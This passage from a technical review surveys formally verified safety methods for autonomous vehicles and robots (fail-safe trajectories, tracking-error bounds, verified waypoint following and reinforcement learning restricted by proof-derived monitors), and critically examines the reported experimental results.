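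At full speed, the car can no longer stop in time once it is less than 8 metres from the zone. The safety layer lets it come that close only if it has a fail-safe trajectory that crosses the oncoming lane before another vehicle could legally get there.

### Planning the emergency motion

The fail-safe trajectory has to be ready within milliseconds, but a path around obstacles is hard to plan that quickly. A car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and the average of those two paths goes straight through it. A solver that gradually improves one path can get stuck on the worse side. A solver can't get stuck like this in a convex problem, because any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted and every local minimum is a global one.

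Pek and Althoff obtain convex problems by deciding whether to swerve before optimising the motion. The software considers swerving only if braking alone would not avoid a collision. It then optimises the motion along the lane, followed by the sideways motion at the speeds it has just fixed. Both calculations penalise abrupt changes, for the passengers' comfort. Tyres have limited grip, so sideways acceleration reduces the braking available. If the tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared in total and a swerve uses 4.8, the car can brake at $\sqrt{8^2-4.8^2}=6.4$. The safe distance depends on the square of the speed, which this type of solver can't handle directly, so the software replaces the curve with straight segments that never fall below it.

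These simplifications can make the optimisation miss a solution, for example when the only solution requires closely coordinated braking and steering. The car then keeps its previous fail-safe trajectory, so it makes less progress but stays safe. The optimisation also assumes that the car follows its trajectory exactly. Pek and Althoff suggest a margin around obstacles to cover tracking errors, but they don't derive its size.

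### Why the car always has a verified plan

The general proof is by induction over planning cycles. At the start, the car is parked in a safe place, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. Suppose that in some later cycle the car is following a verified plan. If the safety layer verifies a new plan, the car may switch to it, and that plan also ends with a fail-safe trajectory. If the layer doesn't verify a new plan, the car continues with the old one and carries out its fail-safe trajectory when it reaches the time-to-react. Either way, the car has a verified plan for the next cycle, and so for every cycle after that.

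The argument depends on the old fail-safe trajectory remaining valid after the traffic has moved, which it does because the earlier prediction already contained every legal move. Gruber and Althoff state as a proposition that, for any given future moment, the area computed from newer measurements lies inside the area computed earlier, since some possibilities have been ruled out and none added. This no longer holds if a road user does something that the earlier prediction excluded, or if the sensors missed someone.

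Pek and colleagues also use the induction to protect against computer faults. The layer stores each verified plan in redundant memory, and the controller reads it from there. If the planner crashes or a calculation takes too long, no new plan arrives, and the controller carries out the stored one to its safe end.

The theorem covers safety but not liveness, so the method's usefulness depends on how often real plans pass verification.

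### Tests with a BMW

In August 2018 Pek and Althoff's team ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series on a fenced test track, at up to 15 metres per second and in weather from sunshine to heavy rain. The obstacles were foam cars and foam pedestrians. The team simulated all moving traffic because the track's safety rules allowed no other road users.

Some of the tests used a deliberately bad planner, which aimed for random speeds and weaved randomly from side to side within the car's physical limits. In one run it accelerated towards a foam car at about 10 metres per second without reacting to it. The safety layer let this continue for 7 seconds, then took over and stopped the car directly in front of the obstacle. In another run the car was travelling faster and could swerve later than it could brake, so the layer steered it into the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 4.4 metres per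 second squared.

The response also depended on which lanes the car was allowed to use. When a simulated vehicle cut in from the left and braked hard, a car restricted to the two left-hand lanes made an emergency stop. In a second run, the other vehicle was closer and the car could also use the hard shoulder, so it swerved there instead. The most violent manoeuvre was a swerve around a pedestrian, with an acceleration of 4.8 metres per second squared. The experimenters had timed the pedestrian's step into the road to match the time-to-react, because otherwise the car would have braked instead of swerving.

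The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. In the three that Pek and Althoff describe in detail, verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds. The tests are good evidence that a real car can follow these emergency trajectories, even on a wet road, but weaker evidence of how the method would perform in traffic, because the scenes were simple and the experimenters chose how the simulated vehicles moved.

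### A planner blind to other traffic

To test the safety layer in busier scenes, the researchers ran it on traffic they had recorded in and around Munich. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, published in Nature Machine Intelligence, reports that the car drove only safe trajectories in critical urban scenes, even with a planner that did not account for other road users.

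Pek's dissertation describes three recorded scenes of this kind. In the first, the car has to turn left across a bicycle lane and oncoming traffic. With an ordinary planner, the layer rejected the turn for about three seconds and slowed the car towards a stop at the junction. As soon as a cyclist had passed, the layer verified the turn, and the car turned ahead of the next oncoming vehicle. With the blind planner, the layer intervened more often and the braking was rougher, peaking at 6 metres per second squared. The car still completed the turn, after standing at the junction for less than two seconds.

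In the second scene, the car changed lanes in dense traffic. At first, a vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane could have accelerated into the gap, so the fail-safe trajectory led back to the original lane. One cycle later, the gap was large enough to complete the change, and the car never had to use its fail-safe trajectory.

The third scene shows that safety depends heavily on which behaviour the prediction treats as legal. A pedestrian looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then crosses in front of the car. Pek's rules forbid pedestrians from crossing in front of passing vehicles, so the standard prediction would not have included this crossing. Pek removed that rule for this pedestrian in advance, a decision he assigns to an additional prediction module. The car then slowed down in time with all three planners. It averaged 6.36 metres per second with the blind planner,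 slightly faster than the 6.09 with the ordinary planner.

Because the people in a recording can't react to the car, these results confirm only that the verified trajectories avoided the recorded traffic. They don't show how drivers would respond to a car that brakes and recovers so often.

### Does allowing for every legal motion make the car too cautious?

*Safe Planning for Self-Driving Via Adaptive Constrained ILQR* (2020) argues that checking reachable sets over the whole planning horizon makes a car over-conservative, and recommends a short safety horizon instead. Pek and Althoff's design already goes much of the way, since it verifies only the first part of the intended motion. However, the check must still cover the time the car needs to reach a safe state. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which uses the same induction for traffic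 hidden from the sensors, explains that a gentler emergency stop takes longer, so the prediction must reach further ahead, other vehicles' possible positions spread out, and more plans fail the check. From 8 metres per second, halving the braking from 4 to 2 metres per second squared doubles the stopping time from two seconds to four.

Pek and Althoff measured how often plans fail on four drives along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim, in commuter traffic on a March afternoon in 2019. A person drove, and the software later treated the driver's steering and acceleration at each moment, held constant for six seconds, as the intended motion. On the drive with the most failures, the layer verified 6,056 of 6,157 attempts. The other 101, or 1.64 percent, would have triggered a fail-safe trajectory. Prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and fail-safe planning 16.1.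 The researchers examined every failure by hand:

| Reason for the failure | Attempts | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Solver found no trajectory, though the situation was safe | 14 | Unjustified |
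| Vehicle drove off the map into a parking area | 7 | Unjustified |

They conclude that the method does not make a car overly conservative. The figures support this only in part. The layer made almost five attempts a second, so a 1.64 percent failure rate means about one failure every 12 seconds over the 21-minute drive, and one unjustified failure every 23 seconds. Passengers would have noticed fewer interventions because failures came in clusters. All seven failures in the parking area, for instance, belong to a single event. Most interventions would also have been mild. The longest unjustified one would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second, though that loss of speed is noticeable on an open road.

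The classification of the failures is also debatable. Pek and Althoff count the 18 due to uncertainty as justified, because a safe car has to allow for what it can't measure. A critic interested in caution could reasonably count them as unjustified, which would raise the unjustified total from 54 to 72 of the 101.

A better implementation could remove many of the failures. Designers could program the planner not to follow other cars too closely, and more reliable solvers and complete maps already exist in principle. Right-of-way rules would remove the largest group of failures, in which the software predicted that oncoming vehicles would turn across the car's path. But each added rule also narrows the guarantee, because a car that relies on others to give way, for example, is no longer protected from a driver who doesn't.

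The study leaves the question largely open for left turns. The driver had the right of way on most of the route, and traffic lights controlled the junctions, so the drives involved little waiting for gaps, the situation in which worst-case prediction causes the most delay. The delay of seconds in the recorded left turn in Munich is encouraging, but it comes from one junction on one occasion.

Pek also asked whether people mind the interventions. In a driving simulator, 31 participants rated an adaptive cruise control, which handles speed and following distance, with and without the safety layer. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four of five highway scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. However, the comparison gave the safety layer an advantage, because only the version with it received information about vehicles cutting in. Neither version steered automatically.

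### Successors

Later planners have kept the reserve trajectory but changed other parts of the system. The approach is now often called contingency planning, and a review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, appeared in January 2026. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), the car's decision-making software chooses among separate behaviours, each of which must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its planned one. A verifier then checks the fail-safe trajectory against the worst-case positions of other traffic.

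*SanDRA* (2025) applies the idea to driving decisions made by a large language model. It computes fail-safe solutions in parallel with the model's choices, and on a highway these may end by handing control to a proven adaptive cruise controller. Pek and Althoff's central claim, that the planner does not itself have to be proven safe, matters most for systems like this one.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) deals with road users hidden behind parked cars or buildings. The car samples several "hopeful" plans and follows one only if, at the next step, it will still have a fallback that is safe against every position other road users could reach. Otherwise, it follows the fallback from the previous step. As before, the safety argument is by induction over planning cycles, and traffic rules limit the reachable sets.

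*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) aims to reduce excessive caution by using reachable sets that the car learns online. If a learned set is smaller than the one the traffic rules imply, the car can accept tighter gaps. However, the guarantee then covers only behaviour inside the learned set, and a legal manoeuvre may fall outside it.

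## Safe planning with proven bounds on tracking error

A fail-safe trajectory protects the car only if the car follows it, which Pek and Althoff assume it does. In practice the car strays from its plan, because the planner must finish in a fraction of a second and so uses a simple model of the car. The model may treat the car as a point that changes speed instantly or turns in perfect arcs, but a real car's tyres slip, its engine responds late and wind pushes it sideways.

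A plan that passes half a metre from a parked van is unsafe if the car can stray 0.7 metres from the planned path, even though the path itself is collision-free. A safe plan has to clear every obstacle by at least the worst tracking error, which is the greatest possible distance between the car's planned and actual positions. Engineers commonly guess this margin, but two methods, FaSTrack and Reachability-based Trajectory Design, compute it before the car drives.

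### One bound for every plan

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of the same name, short for Fast and Safe Tracking. A longer paper with the same short title (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) gives the fuller theory. In FaSTrack, the planner uses a simple planning model, while a detailed tracking model represents the real vehicle, including disturbances such as wind.

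The bound comes from a game of pursuit. The vehicle's controller tries to stay close to the planned position, while the planner and the disturbance try to get away from it. No real planner tries to escape from its own car, but a bound that holds against one that does also holds for every plan the planning model can produce. If $r$ is the vehicle's state relative to the plan and $\ell$ measures the error, the value of the game is

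$$V(r)=\sup_{\text{planner, disturbance}}\ \inf_{\text{controller}}\ \max_{t}\ \ell\bigl(r(t)\bigr),$$

the largest error that will ever occur from that starting point if both sides play perfectly. The states with the lowest value form an invariant, and the greatest distance from the plan within this set is the tracking error bound.

The game can be solved by hand for a car on a straight road. Suppose the planning model is a point that can jump to any speed between 8 and 12 metres per second, while the car can speed up or brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car is level with the point, both are moving at 12 metres per second, and the point drops to 8, the car takes a second to slow down and ends up 2 metres ahead. A better controller keeps the car 1 metre behind the point when the point moves at 12 and 1 metre ahead when it moves at 8. The same drop then takes the car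 from 1 metre behind to 1 metre ahead, so the error never exceeds 1 metre. A disturbance of up to 1 metre per second squared raises this bound to 1.33 metres. Letting the point choose any speed from 0 to 12 raises the bound to 9 metres even without a disturbance, which gives the designer good reason to restrict the planning model.

All of this happens offline, and the results go into look-up tables. As it drives, the car enlarges each obstacle it senses by the bound, and any planner can then find a path around the enlarged obstacles. The car needs to use the controller from the game only when the tracking error is close to the bound. At other times it can use a smoother or more economical one.

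Chen and colleagues simulated a small car with five state variables (position in two directions, heading, speed and turn rate) following a planning model that moves at a constant 0.1 units per second. The bound on tracking error was 0.065 units, and under random disturbances the actual error stayed below 0.05 whenever the car used the controller from the game. The car avoided three obstacles that were not known in advance. Looking up each control command took about 2 milliseconds. In a second simulation, a quadcopter's tracking error stayed within its bound of 0.9 metres even though the simulated wind always blew in the worst direction.

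Sometimes the vehicle cannot keep up with the planning model, and no fixed bound on the tracking error exists. The method then gives a bound that grows with time, which still works if the planner plans only a few seconds ahead. A growing bound can also shorten the journey, because the planner needs only a small margin for the near future. One simulated quadcopter flight took 13.4 seconds with a growing bound and 14.6 seconds with the largest bound applied throughout.

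The standard offline technique solves the game on a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, 2017). The five-variable car needed a grid of about 55 million points and took 23 hours. Adding a sixth variable with 30 grid values would increase the time to about a month at the same rate. The quadcopter has ten variables, but its equations split into parts with at most four each. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using Deepreach* (2024) combines the method with DeepReach, which replaces the grid with a neural network to handle more variables. The network only approximates the solution, so the resulting bound must be checked separately before it counts as proven.

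### A reachable set for each trajectory

A single error bound for every possible plan must cover plans that no sensible planner would choose. In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2020) argue that FaSTrack can be excessively conservative because it bounds the error for "too many" trajectories. They add that solving the game on a grid does not guarantee a large enough error bound.

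Their own method, Reachability-based Trajectory Design (RTD), limits the planner to a family of trajectories described by a few numbers. For one robot these parameters are a turn rate and a speed, which stay constant for the length of the plan. The method then bounds the tracking error separately for each trajectory in the family:

$$\bigl|x_{\text{robot}}(t)-x_{\text{plan}}(t)\bigr|\ \le\ \int_0^t g(\tau,k)\,d\tau$$

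Here $k$ stands for the parameters and $g$ bounds how fast the error can grow. The plan starts at the robot's predicted position, so the error starts at zero.

Offline, the method computes the reachable set for every $k$, meaning all the ground that any part of the robot's body could cover while following that trajectory. The result is a polynomial $w(p,k)$ that is at least 1 whenever the robot could touch the point $p$. At run time, the robot turns each obstacle into a list of points and solves

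$$\text{minimise } J(k)\quad\text{so that}\quad w(p,k)<1\ \text{ for every obstacle point } p,$$

where the cost $J$ is typically the distance to the next waypoint. Each point rules out all the parameters that could bring the robot into contact with it. For a car passing a parked van, the van's near corner might exclude every sharp right turn and, at high speed, some gentle ones, because the tracking error is larger there.

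A finite list of points can represent a solid obstacle because the robot is too wide to move far between them. One of the robots in the experiments is a disc 76 centimetres across. If the software enlarges an obstacle by 5 centimetres and places points 37 centimetres apart along the new edge, the robot can't move far enough between two of them to reach the real obstacle.

Unlike FaSTrack, RTD relies on an unproven error bound. Kousik and colleagues fitted $g$ to simulated runs, using a curve that lies above all the errors they observed, but did not prove that larger errors are impossible. The rest of the method is proven, but the proof depends on this curve. Chen and colleagues made this point about an early version of RTD and suggested that FaSTrack could supply the missing bound. *REFINE* (2022), a later method in the same line, computes its reachable sets from a full model of the vehicle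 together with its controller, which is designed to resist modelling errors.

### Always having another safe plan

Kousik and colleagues call planning persistently feasible if the robot always has either a new safe plan or a safe way to stop before its current plan runs out. The argument is again an induction over planning cycles, with braking as the fail-safe. It places conditions on the length of each plan and on how far the robot can see.

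The robot looks for its next plan while it executes the current one. If it finds none within the time limit $\tau_{\text{plan}}$, it brakes, and it must stop inside the area it has already checked. Each plan must therefore cover at least the distance the robot travels in $\tau_{\text{plan}}$ plus its stopping distance. Making each plan last at least $\tau_{\text{plan}}$ plus the stopping time would also ensure this, but the plan would be longer than necessary, because a braking robot covers less ground than one that holds its speed. For example, a car that drives at 15 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in 3 seconds over 22.5 metres. If it replans every half-second, it needs 30 metres for half a second of driving followed by a full stop, and a 2-second plan at constant speed covers that distance. The rule based on time would require a 3.5-second plan, which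 covers 52.5 metres.

The sensors must then see at least

$$D\ \ge\ (T+\tau_{\text{plan}})\,v_{\max}+2\varepsilon,$$

where $T$ is the length of the plan, $v_{\max}$ the top speed and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The car in the example needs to see 37.5 metres plus twice its position error with the 2-second plan, and 60 metres plus the same allowance with the longer one.

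The theorem also assumes that the braking path does not leave the checked area sideways, even in a curve. Kousik and colleagues confirmed this by testing for the car-like robot in their experiments. The theorem further assumes that all obstacles stand still. A cyclist could ride into the checked area after the car had committed to it, so driving in traffic would require the kind of prediction that Pek and Althoff use.

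### Simulations and small robots

Kousik and colleagues compared RTD with two planners that have no such guarantee. One grows a tree of randomly chosen motions, and the other optimises the motion directly over the detailed model. The robots were a Segway that crossed a room full of randomly placed boxes and a small car-like Rover that had to change lanes around obstacles on a mock road. Each planner had half a second per plan and realistic sensor ranges, and each drove the same 1,000 random scenes per robot:

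| Planner | Segway: reached goal | Segway: crashed | Rover: reached goal | Rover: crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTD | 96.3% | 0% | 95.4% | 0% |
| Random tree | 78.2% | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| Direct optimisation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RTD still never crashed, and reached almost as many goals, when the researchers cut the sensor range to the minimum that the theorem allows. Direct optimisation failed because it was too slow near obstacles. With 10 seconds per plan and a view of the whole room, it reached 97 percent of the Segway's goals. On the mock road, the random tree reached more goals than RTD because a simple, structured road suits hand-tuned rules, but it also crashed once.

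The same experiments show how hard it is to guess a safety margin. The Segway's body has a radius of 38 centimetres. When the researchers kept its centre 45 centimetres from obstacles, both comparison planners still crashed occasionally, even with 10 seconds to plan. A distance of 65 centimetres prevented every crash, but it reduced the share of goals reached from 86 to 72 percent for the random tree and from 97 to 84 percent for direct optimisation.

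RTD's crash-free record in simulation confirms that the method and its code work as designed. It does not test the error bound, because the simulated robots followed the same detailed model used to produce the bound and always had exact position data. The hardware trials are a better test of the bound, though a small one. The Segway drove at up to 1.25 metres per second among boxes that the team scattered just before each run. The Rover drove at 1 to 1.5 metres per second in 26 trials, eight of them filmed, without a crash. Planning for both robots allowed for 10 centimetres of position error.

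RTD also has no proof of liveness. In one simulated room, the route planner kept directing the Segway towards a gap that RTD would not enter, so the robot stayed where it was. The other two planners had found a way round when they were given more time and information about the whole room.

*Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (Vaskov, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to a full-size passenger car simulated in CarSim, which models the engine, chassis and tyres. The car drove at up to 15 metres per second on a two-lane road and avoided randomly placed obstacles that it could detect only within sensor range. In one run it slowed from about 15 to about 8 metres per second over two lane changes. This is a fairer test than the small robots' simulations, because CarSim's car differs from the planner's model. However, the bounds on that difference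 came from comparing the two in simulation, and the obstacles were again stationary.

### Proving that a car follows its waypoints

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, include a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for tracking error in the safety property. A planner supplies waypoints, each with a position, a curvature $\kappa$ for the path leading to it, and a lowest and highest permitted speed. The path is a straight line or a circular arc. Since no vehicle follows an arc perfectly, the proof widens it by $\varepsilon$ on each side and allows the vehicle to be anywhere in the resulting band.

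The model is a hybrid program like the one for the straight road, with steering added. The controller may choose any acceleration that leaves enough room to meet the speed limits at the waypoint. For the upper limit $v_h$, the vehicle must either stay below the limit for the whole control cycle or satisfy

$$(1+|\kappa|\varepsilon)^2\left(vT+\frac{aT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+aT)^2-v_h^2}{2B}\right)+\varepsilon\ \le\ \text{distance to the waypoint}.$$

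As before, $T$ is the longest control cycle and $B$ the maximum braking. The distance is the larger of the forward and sideways distances. The large bracket is the one-cycle braking calculation, except that the vehicle slows to $v_h$ instead of stopping. The factor in front allows for a vehicle that cuts the corner along the inside of the band and so has less road left. Suppose a car coasts at 10 metres per second towards a waypoint with a speed limit of 5, with $B=4$, $T=0.5$ and a tolerance of 1 metre. It needs 15.4 metres on a straight road and 16.8 on a curve with a radius of 20 metres.

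The safety theorem states that whenever the vehicle is within $\varepsilon$ of its waypoint, its speed is within the limits. The invariant behind the theorem also keeps the vehicle inside the band. A second theorem covers liveness, and it combines the two kinds of bracket:

$$[\textit{program}]\bigl(\text{moving, with the waypoint ahead}\ \rightarrow\ \langle\textit{follow}\rangle\ \text{at the waypoint, within the speed limits}\bigr)$$

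The vehicle can still reach the waypoint at a legal speed through some sequence of permitted accelerations, no matter how long it has been driving or which permitted choices its controller has made. In the sequence that the proof constructs, the vehicle first accelerates or brakes until its speed is within the limits, then holds that speed so that its distance from the waypoint keeps falling.

The theorem proves that the safety layer allows accelerations that lead to the waypoint, but not that the actual controller will choose them. It also applies only while the vehicle is moving, so it does not cover a car that has stopped to let others pass, as it often must before a left turn.

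Bohrer and colleagues had to guide KeYmaera X by hand 279 times for the safety proof and 589 times for the liveness proof, mostly to simplify formulas. As with the straight-road proof, engineers can reuse both proofs for any vehicle that fits the model.

### From the model to machine code

The tool VeriPhy turns the proved model into a program that can run on a vehicle. ModelPlex first derives the controller monitor and the model monitor. VeriPhy then combines them with a fallback, here full braking, and compiles the result to machine code. Theorem provers check each step, and together the proofs show that the original model permits every action of the finished program.

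VeriPhy's earlier trial used a slow robot that moved in a straight line and could set its speed directly. The waypoint follower extended the method to a vehicle that steers and has to accelerate and brake. If the model monitor fails, the vehicle brakes, but the guarantee no longer applies.

### How often the simulated car fitted the model

Bohrer and colleagues tested the system in AirSim, a driving simulator whose physics is more detailed than their model. They used a tolerance of 1 metre and three courses: a rectangular one with medium turns, one with tight turns, and a fast one in the shape of a clover leaf. A "bang-bang" controller steered hard left or hard right. Three others, PD1 to PD3, steered in proportion to the error and drove progressively faster on the first two courses. Amateur human drivers provided a baseline. The table gives the model monitor's failure rate, with the average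 speed in metres per second in brackets:

| Course | Bang-bang | PD1 | PD2 | PD3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 36.8% (4.3) | 8.2% (6.3) | 8.5% (7.2) | 14% (12.6) | 41.3% (9.9) |
| Tight turns | 18.6% (3.8) | 4.0% (4.0) | 6.8% (4.4) | 11% (4.7) | 21.1% (9.7) |
| Clover | did not finish | 66% (29.5) | 66% (29.5) | 66% (29.5) | 48% (28.9) |

More aggressive controllers violated the model's assumptions more often. On the tight turns, PD3 drove 19 percent faster than PD1 and failed the model monitor almost three times as often. Harsh steering was as much a cause of failure as speed, since the bang-bang controller was the slowest on both courses it finished but had the highest failure rate of the four automatic controllers. The controller monitor failed far less often, always in under 5 percent of cases, so the controllers mostly chose permitted actions, but the simulated car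 then moved in ways the model did not predict.

Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, which is true of the first two courses but not of the clover leaf. There, at close to motorway speed, the automatic controllers were outside the guarantee about two-thirds of the time, so the absence of violations is an experimental result that does not follow from the proof.

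A larger tolerance would reduce these failures, but the planner would have to keep a wider band clear. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so even with a 1-metre tolerance it could satisfy the theorem and still leave its lane. Ishii's simulated drive with Autoware showed that tighter tracking is possible, at least in some conditions.

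### What the planner still has to get right

The waypoint theorems do not cover obstacles, so the car avoids collisions only if the planner chooses bands free of other road users and speed limits that suit the road. Bohrer and colleagues left obstacles out because a direct proof of collision avoidance needs assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move, and makes liveness hard even to state. Leaving them out also means the monitor can be reused with any planner, including one that another team has verified separately.

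The proofs also assume perfect sensing. An engineer can enlarge $\varepsilon$ to cover a known maximum position error, but the experiments did not test this adjustment because AirSim gave the car its exact position. If a real car's position estimate drifts by 2 metres, the monitor may place the car in the middle of its band when it is actually in the oncoming lane.

In a left turn across traffic, safety also depends on when the car clears the junction. The theorems limit where the car can be and how fast it passes each waypoint, but not when it arrives. Between waypoints, the car may drive below the lower speed limit if it has room to speed up again. A plan based on a 3.5-second crossing therefore needs a separate bound on the crossing time. FaSTrack's bound does cover timing, because it limits the car's distance from its planned position at each moment.

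## Safe reinforcement learning restricted to proven actions

A planner can work out a motion before the car moves, but a learning agent has to try actions to find out what they lead to. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer introduced Justified Speculative Control, an algorithm that lets the agent try only actions that a proof covers. It uses the controller monitor and the model monitor that ModelPlex derives from the proof.

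### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm works with any learner that has a *choose* function, which picks an action from a list, and an *update* function, which adjusts the learner after each step. Below, $CM$ is the controller monitor, $MM$ is the model monitor, and $E$ is the environment, which returns the state that follows an action.

| Line | Program | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *prev := curr := init* | Start in a state that meets the proof's initial condition |
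| 3 | *u := nothing* | Note that the car has not acted yet |
| 4 | *while not done(curr)* | Repeat the lines below until the run ends |
| 5 | *if MM(prev, u, curr)* | Check that the last movement fits the verified model |
| 6 | *u := choose(actions with CM(a, curr))* | If it does, let the agent pick among the actions that pass the controller monitor |
| 7–8 | *else u := choose(all actions)* | If it doesn't, let the agent pick any action |
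| 9 | *prev := curr* | Remember the current state |
| 10 | *curr := E(u, prev)* | Carry out the action and observe the new state |
| 11 | *update(prev, u, curr)* | Let the agent learn from the result |

(The printed listing never updates the action that it tests in line 5. The paper's formal definition uses the last executed action, as the table does.)

Suppose the car is 52 metres from a fixed obstacle and approaching it at 20 metres per second, with no disturbance and half a second between decisions. It can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, coast, or brake at 5. The agent has not acted yet, so the check on line 5 passes. The car needs 54.35 metres to stop if it accelerates for one step before braking, 50 if it coasts for one step first, and 40 if it brakes immediately, so line 6 allows only coasting and braking. If the agent coasts, the car is 42 metres from the obstacle half a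 second later, and *update* records how good that step was. The car moved as the model predicted, so line 5 passes again. Coasting again would still require 50 metres, so the agent must brake, and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

Unlike an unrestricted agent, this one never finds out what accelerating at 52 metres would have done.

If the model is accurate and the model monitor raises no false alarms, lines 7 and 8 never run. Both conditions matter, because any alarm gives the agent the full list of actions, including unsafe ones. (What the agent does after a genuine alarm belongs to a later section.)

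### A theorem that covers training

The safety theorem starts from a verified formula

$$\textit{init}\rightarrow[(\textit{ctrl};\textit{plant})^*]\,\textit{safe},$$

in which *ctrl* is the controller's part of the program and *plant* is the car's motion. It also assumes an accurate model, which Fulton and Platzer define as follows: for every state $s$ and action $u$,

$$(s,u(s))\in[\![\textit{ctrl}]\!]\ \Rightarrow\ (u(s),E(s,u))\in[\![\textit{plant}]\!].$$

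The double brackets denote all the before-and-after state pairs that a program allows, and $u(s)$ is the state after the controller has set its action but before the car has moved. In words, whenever the model permits an action, the motion that actually follows is one the model allows. Under these assumptions, every state the agent reaches while learning satisfies *safe*.

The proof reuses the invariant $J$ from the original safety proof. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, write the argument out for a successor to the algorithm. The safety proof has already established the three properties that every invariant needs:

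$$\textit{init}\rightarrow J,\qquad J\rightarrow\textit{safe},\qquad J\rightarrow[\textit{ctrl};\textit{plant}]\,J.$$

On the straight road, $J$ means that the gap to the obstacle exceeds the stopping distance. The agent starts in a state where $J$ holds. Suppose $J$ holds at some step. The agent's next action has passed the controller monitor, so *ctrl* could have chosen it, and since the model is accurate, *plant* could have produced the motion that followed. The step is therefore one run of *ctrl; plant*, and every such run preserves $J$. By induction, $J$ holds at every step, and $J$ implies *safe*.

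This argument does not depend on the reward, the learning rule or how much the agent has learned, so it covers every action from the first random one in training to the last one of the finished policy. A badly designed reward or a bug in *update* can make the car drive uselessly, but it can't make it hit the obstacle while the model holds. A check on a finished network cannot protect anyone during training, and Fulton and Platzer consider such checks appropriate only when training is harmless.

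Developers often extract the policy after training and run it without the learning program. The theorem extends to an extracted policy if the developer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe. The fallback is needed because the agent may never have visited some states during training, and its learned values can't be relied on to identify safe actions there. The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to leave the controller monitor running after deployment.

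Like the formula for the straight road, the theorem still holds if line 6 yields no permitted action, because the learning process then ends. The engineer must therefore make sure that at least one action is always permitted, as braking is on the straight road.

### Cruise control without crashes

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on a simulated adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another along a straight line. The state is the gap between the cars and their relative speed. The follower may always open the gap. It may close the gap only after passing a one-cycle test like the one for the fixed obstacle, and it may hold its relative speed only when that speed is zero.

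The learner used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The entry estimates the total discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner moves the entry towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The restricted and the ordinary learner used the same method.

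After training, the researchers ran each policy from every starting state for which a safe policy existed and sorted the runs by outcome. A run was "steady" if the follower neither crashed nor lost the lead car.

| Training steps | Restricted: crash | Restricted: fell behind | Restricted: steady | Ordinary: crash | Ordinary: fell behind | Ordinary: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
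| 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The restricted learner had no crashes even after 1,000 steps, because the monitor prevents crashes whether or not the agent has learned anything. It also reached a steady state from 473 starting states, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner, which supports the paper's claim that the restriction makes learning more efficient. However, the table shows that the restricted learner fell behind from 12,375 starting states, more than five times as many as the ordinary learner, although the paper's text says it fell behind from significantly fewer.

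Each row covers 12,848 starting states for each learner. After 100,000 steps, the ordinary policy crashed from 10,492 of them, or 82 percent. The restricted policy crashed from none, but it fell behind in 10,091 more cases than the ordinary policy and followed steadily in only 401 more. It still failed at its objective from 96 percent of the starting states.

Some of this failure may come from too little training. With three actions, the table of values has more than 38,000 entries. If a training step means a single action, even 100,000 steps would give fewer than three visits per entry on average. The slow rise from 289 to 473 steady states is consistent with this, and the ordinary learner did even worse at following. The envelope may also have made the task harder by letting the follower hold its relative speed only at exactly zero. More training or a better envelope might have raised the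 steady count, but the safety theorem does not guarantee that either would.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Justified Speculative Control removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, but a safety layer can instead let the agent propose any action and then change it. Krasowski and colleagues sort the methods into action replacement, action projection and action masking. In the formulas below, $\varphi(s,a)=1$ means the layer has verified action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mathcal A_\varphi(s)$ is the set of verified actions in $s$.

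Replacement executes a verified proposal and otherwise substitutes an action from a fixed rule $\psi$:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\begin{cases}a & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The rule may always return an emergency action such as full braking, or it may draw a verified action at random.

Projection executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{so that}\quad\varphi(s,\hat a)=1.$$

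Masking changes the policy itself. For a policy $\pi$ that gives each of a few actions a probability, the masked policy is

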